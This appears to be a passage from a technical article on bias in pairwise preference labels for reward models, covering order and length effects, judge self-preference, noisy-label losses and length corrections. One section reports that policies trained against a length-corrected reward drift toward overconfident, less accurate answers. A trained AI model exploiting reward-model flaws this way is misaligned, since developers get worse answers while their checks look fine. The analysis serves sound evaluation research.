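When the dataset records the slot and the order varies, a fit can include the order effect b alongside the rewards. DIAL, which Cai and colleagues propose for language-model judges, does this for each judge. They prove that the data can separate b from quality if the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through others, and include at least one loop around which the order effects don't cancel.

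One pair shown in both orders is the simplest such loop. A loop can also work when each pair appears in only one order. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the quality differences cancel and the log-odds add up to 3b.

The condition fails if judges only compare concise answers with padded ones and the concise answer always comes first. Any loop of comparisons then alternates between the two styles, so the order effects cancel. An order effect of 0.5 then looks exactly like an extra reward of 0.5 for brevity, and more labels from the same design can't separate them.

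Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt and therefore no loops. A fit can instead use features that responses share across prompts. When order is random, feature differences don't predict the slot, so the fit can estimate b from the whole dataset even though no single prompt provides enough information.

OSCAR, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives each judge a sensitivity and three bias terms, for slot, relative length and whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. They applied it to 65,208 judgments from four datasets. On judgments not used for fitting, adding the slot term alone reduced the log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14–23%, while adding the length term alone reduced it by at most 1%.

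The size of a prediction gain is a poor measure of how much a context effect distorts the ranking. If one model usually writes longer answers, a fit without a length term can still predict the judgments well by raising that model's score. When answer order is random, the scores can't account for a slot effect in this way, so leaving it out hurts prediction more. These figures therefore don't show that length matters less than order.

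Adding the slot term also moved GPT-4 from second to first on MT-Bench, ahead of claude-v1. The order of all six models then matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes on the same responses. The scores also predicted individual human votes slightly better, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560.

When each pair appears equally often in both orders, an order effect is unlikely to change the leader unless the top scores are very close. Uneven presentation may explain the change here. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, report that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first in GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench. That would inflate its score if judges favored the second slot. They estimate a lean toward the second slot, but their 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, so the lean could be zero or slightly toward the first.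 Liu and colleagues also used other judgments, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Simulations with known answers show how much omitting a bias term can distort results when order and length are related. With 10,000 judgments, OSCAR identified the best of eight models in 96 of 100 runs, while a fit with a length term but no slot term did so in 12. For a fit with no bias terms, the 95% intervals contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% of the time with 10,000, because more data narrowed them around the wrong value. The simulated judges followed OSCAR's own equation, so these results don't test whether real judges do.

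Liu and colleagues also give a case that OSCAR can't resolve. Two models come from different families, each family supplies one judge, and both judges split their votes evenly. The models may be equally good and the judges unbiased, or the first model may be better by 1 while both judges lean by 1 toward the second model's family. Judges from a third family can distinguish these possibilities if they don't favor either of the other two families.

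An order term assumes that a judge has the same bias in every judgment. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes factorBT, a model in which a worker sometimes judges quality and at other times reacts only to irrelevant features, such as position on the screen or background design. This model suits the judge who skims a fifth of the router pairs and picks the longer answer in each of them. The concise answer wins 48% of his judgments, and dividing that by 80%, the share of pairs he reads carefully, gives the correct 60%. Crowd-BT, an older model, treats biased workers as random and gets no information from their biased answers.

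Developers who use factorBT must list the irrelevant features in advance. Screen position is an uncontroversial choice, but listing length means assuming that longer answers are never better for being longer.

A judge without any order effect may still disagree with people, so DIAL adds a step that uses a small number of human comparisons. It looks for a few patterns in the judges' scores, including what the judges agree on and the main ways they differ, and assumes that human scores are some combination of these patterns. For 50 responses and three known patterns, the theory implies that about a sixteenth as many human labels would give the same expected error. If human preferences don't fit the patterns, collecting more human labels can't remove the resulting error, so DIAL can also rely less on the language models. Because this step is fitted to people's choices, it won't remove a preference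 for padding if people have that preference too.

### Losses designed for noisy labels

Other remedies change the training loss and leave the context unmeasured. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses with a simple property: the loss for a reward gap g and the loss for −g always add up to the same constant K. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the expected loss is

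(1 − ε) × loss(g) + ε × loss(−g) = εK + (1 − 2ε) × loss(g).

If ε is below one half, the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the reward function that minimizes the loss is the same as with clean labels. The logistic loss doesn't have this property.

The padded answer gains its lead in another way. A lean of 0.7 lowers the concise answer's choice rate from 60% to 43%, which is equivalent to flipping 29% of the labels that favor the concise answer and none of those that favor the padded one. Take the sigmoid loss, a symmetric loss equal to one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. If g is the fitted lead of the concise answer, its expected loss is

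0.43 × [1 − σ(g)] + 0.57 × σ(g) = 0.43 + 0.14 × σ(g).

This is smallest when σ(g) is as close to zero as possible, so training increases the padded answer's lead as far as the model allows. Training with the logistic loss would also put the padded answer ahead, but only by 0.3.

Knowing the overall flip rate doesn't help either. Nishimori and colleagues describe an earlier method, Robust DPO, that uses a known rate to undo the effect of random flips. In the router example, the lean changes the equivalent of 17% of all labels. Assuming that these flips were random, the correction would estimate the concise answer's true choice rate as

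(0.43 − 0.17) / (1 − 2 × 0.17) = 39%.

The correction would increase the padded answer's lead from 0.3 to about 0.46. It assumes that random flips have pulled the result toward 50%, so it moves the result back away from 50%.

Symmetric losses are much better suited to careless clicking than to favoritism. Nishimori and colleagues allow different error rates for the first and second response in a pair, and their example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. If either model can appear in either slot, the annotator's errors depend on which model wrote the better response, and a rate for each slot can't describe that. The annotator is also wrong 100% of the time when GPT-3.5's response is better, while the guarantee requires error rates below 50%.

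*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates each pair's rate from the two responses' average length, the absolute difference between their lengths, and similar measures of the policy's probabilities and rewards. The estimated rate controls how much each label counts. A label with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect, and above 50% training moves toward the response that the judge rejected.

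None of these features changes when the two responses swap places, so the model can use them to learn that judges make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that the mistakes favor the longer response. To explain the router labels while keeping the concise answer ahead by 0.4, it would need a flip rate of 88%. If another pair has the same features but the longer answer is truly better by 0.4, judges with the same bias choose the longer answer 75% of the time. No flip rate can produce that, because without flips the rate is 60%, and flips can only move it between 60% and 40%. Adding 0.7 to the longer answer's reward fits both pairs exactly without any flips, so training will tend to put the bias into the reward.

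Adding the signed length difference would allow for flips toward longer responses. But the original ambiguity would then return, because judges who flip toward longer responses and judges who value length can produce the same labels. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO recovers the clean result, but only if its estimate of the flip rates is accurate. Their proof that the estimate converges assumes accurate preference predictions.

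FA-DPO's features are better suited to uneven noise. In the earlier example, noise shrank some small gaps to 0.19 of their size, about the effect of a 40% flip rate on those pairs. If length or the policy's uncertainty predicts which pairs are noisy, FA-DPO could restore the gaps and the correct order. It would fail if the noisiest pairs are those with a subtle factual error, unless one of its features correlates with such errors.

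### Correcting for length

A developer who suspects a length bias can try to make the reward unrelated to length. Suppose 140 extra words usually bring facts worth 0.3 to the reader, and the judges' bias toward length adds another 0.7. The labels then favor the longer answer by 1.0. The correction removes the full 1.0, including the 0.3 for useful facts, so it undervalues complete answers.

The editing experiment allows a narrower correction because it measures the lean with the facts held fixed. The developer can add 0.005 per extra word to the predicted log-odds during fitting, keep that number fixed, and leave it out when scoring responses. For the router pair, the fitted gap becomes −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, which is the correct value. For answers with useful extra facts, the 0.3 stays in the reward. The lean may differ between kinds of prompts, so the edits need to cover the kinds that developers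 will use the reward on.

Even an accurate correction for length can make the policy worse if the reward has other faults. Suppose a careful answer is better than a short, blunt one by 0.3. The reward model adds 0.7 for the careful answer's length and 0.5 for the blunt answer's confident tone, so the careful answer leads by 0.5. Removing the 0.7 length bonus puts the blunt answer ahead by 0.2. If the two answers start out equally likely, the correction raises the blunt one's probability at λ = 20 from under 0.01% to 98%.

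Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of result reward bias substitution, and their example of it in training is the length penalty mentioned earlier. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an existing reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, and they ran each setting with four random seeds.

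The penalty made the responses shorter and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and made them express more confidence. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so Lamparth and colleagues attribute the changes to the penalty.

They interpret the result as optimization moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation may be that a model pushed to be brief drops its caveats and reasoning, which would make it sound surer and answer less accurately even if the reward model did not favor confident answers. Comparing it with a model that is only instructed to write equally short answers could help test this. Under either explanation, the developer has the same practical problem, because the length statistics improved while the answers got worse.

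Developers often check a correction by measuring how strongly the corrected reward depends on length in a fixed set of responses. If they also used that set to calculate the correction, the dependence can disappear by construction. The trained policy then writes responses with a different mix of features, where the same correction may be too large or too small, and the check wouldn't catch this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even when the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

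Evaluating the policy's own responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it, provided that the tester tracks features besides the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing from at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published works on mitigation that they surveyed reported enough to establish that a method had removed a bias without moving or overcorrecting it. They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models and found that evaluation on a fixed set could hide failures of these corrections too.

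### Matching tests to effects

The table assumes that each response has an equal chance of appearing first.

| Context effect | Test that reveals it | What random order does to it | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal first-slot advantage for both responses | Same pair in both orders | Leaves only flattening | Recorded slots and varied order |
| First-slot advantage that grows with length | Long and short versions with the same facts, in both orders | Leaves half the difference in advantage as a reward shift | The total shift toward length, averaged over both orders |
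| Preference for length or format | Edited versions with the same content | Leaves the reward shift in place | The size of the preference, measured apart from useful content |
| Decoys | Same pair with randomly assigned companions | Leaves any one-sided shift in place | Pairs judged alone, or companions balanced between styles |
| Preference for the judge's own model family | Judges from other families | Leaves the reward shift in place | Outside judges with no lean of their own |
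| Uneven attention | Planted errors of known importance | Leaves the unevenness in place | More careful judgments, or features that predict where judges are unreliable |

Collecting more labels is an expensive way to make up for judges' uneven attention. The same inverse-square rule applies as for flattened gaps, so if judges are only 0.19 times as sensitive to accuracy as to clarity, detecting a small gap in accuracy takes about 28 times as many labels as detecting an equal gap in clarity. Giving judges a source to check against may cost less.

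### Experiments for the open cases

To test the combined effect of length and slot, researchers could take several hundred prompts, each with a long and a short answer containing the same facts, and show every pair in both orders to people and to language models. The average over the two orders would give the total shift toward length used in the table's correction.

To test for decoy effects, the experiment with randomly assigned companions should use ordinary chatbot responses. If the effect were as large as the average in the original consumer study, about 115 judgments in each group would usually be enough to detect it. With 2,000 judgments in each group, spread over many prompts, a null result would rule out shifts larger than about 0.06. In that case, decoys would matter little for most reward models, even if they were common and one-sided.

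Testing whether the remedies improve a trained policy requires a separate experiment with a known true reward. One could use a fixed "gold" reward model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues did, and add an order effect, a length preference and decoy shifts of chosen sizes to its labels. One would then train reward models with and without each correction, optimize policies against them at several strengths, and score the results with the gold model. The prompts should include some for which longer answers are better, because otherwise a method that just penalizes length would appear to work.
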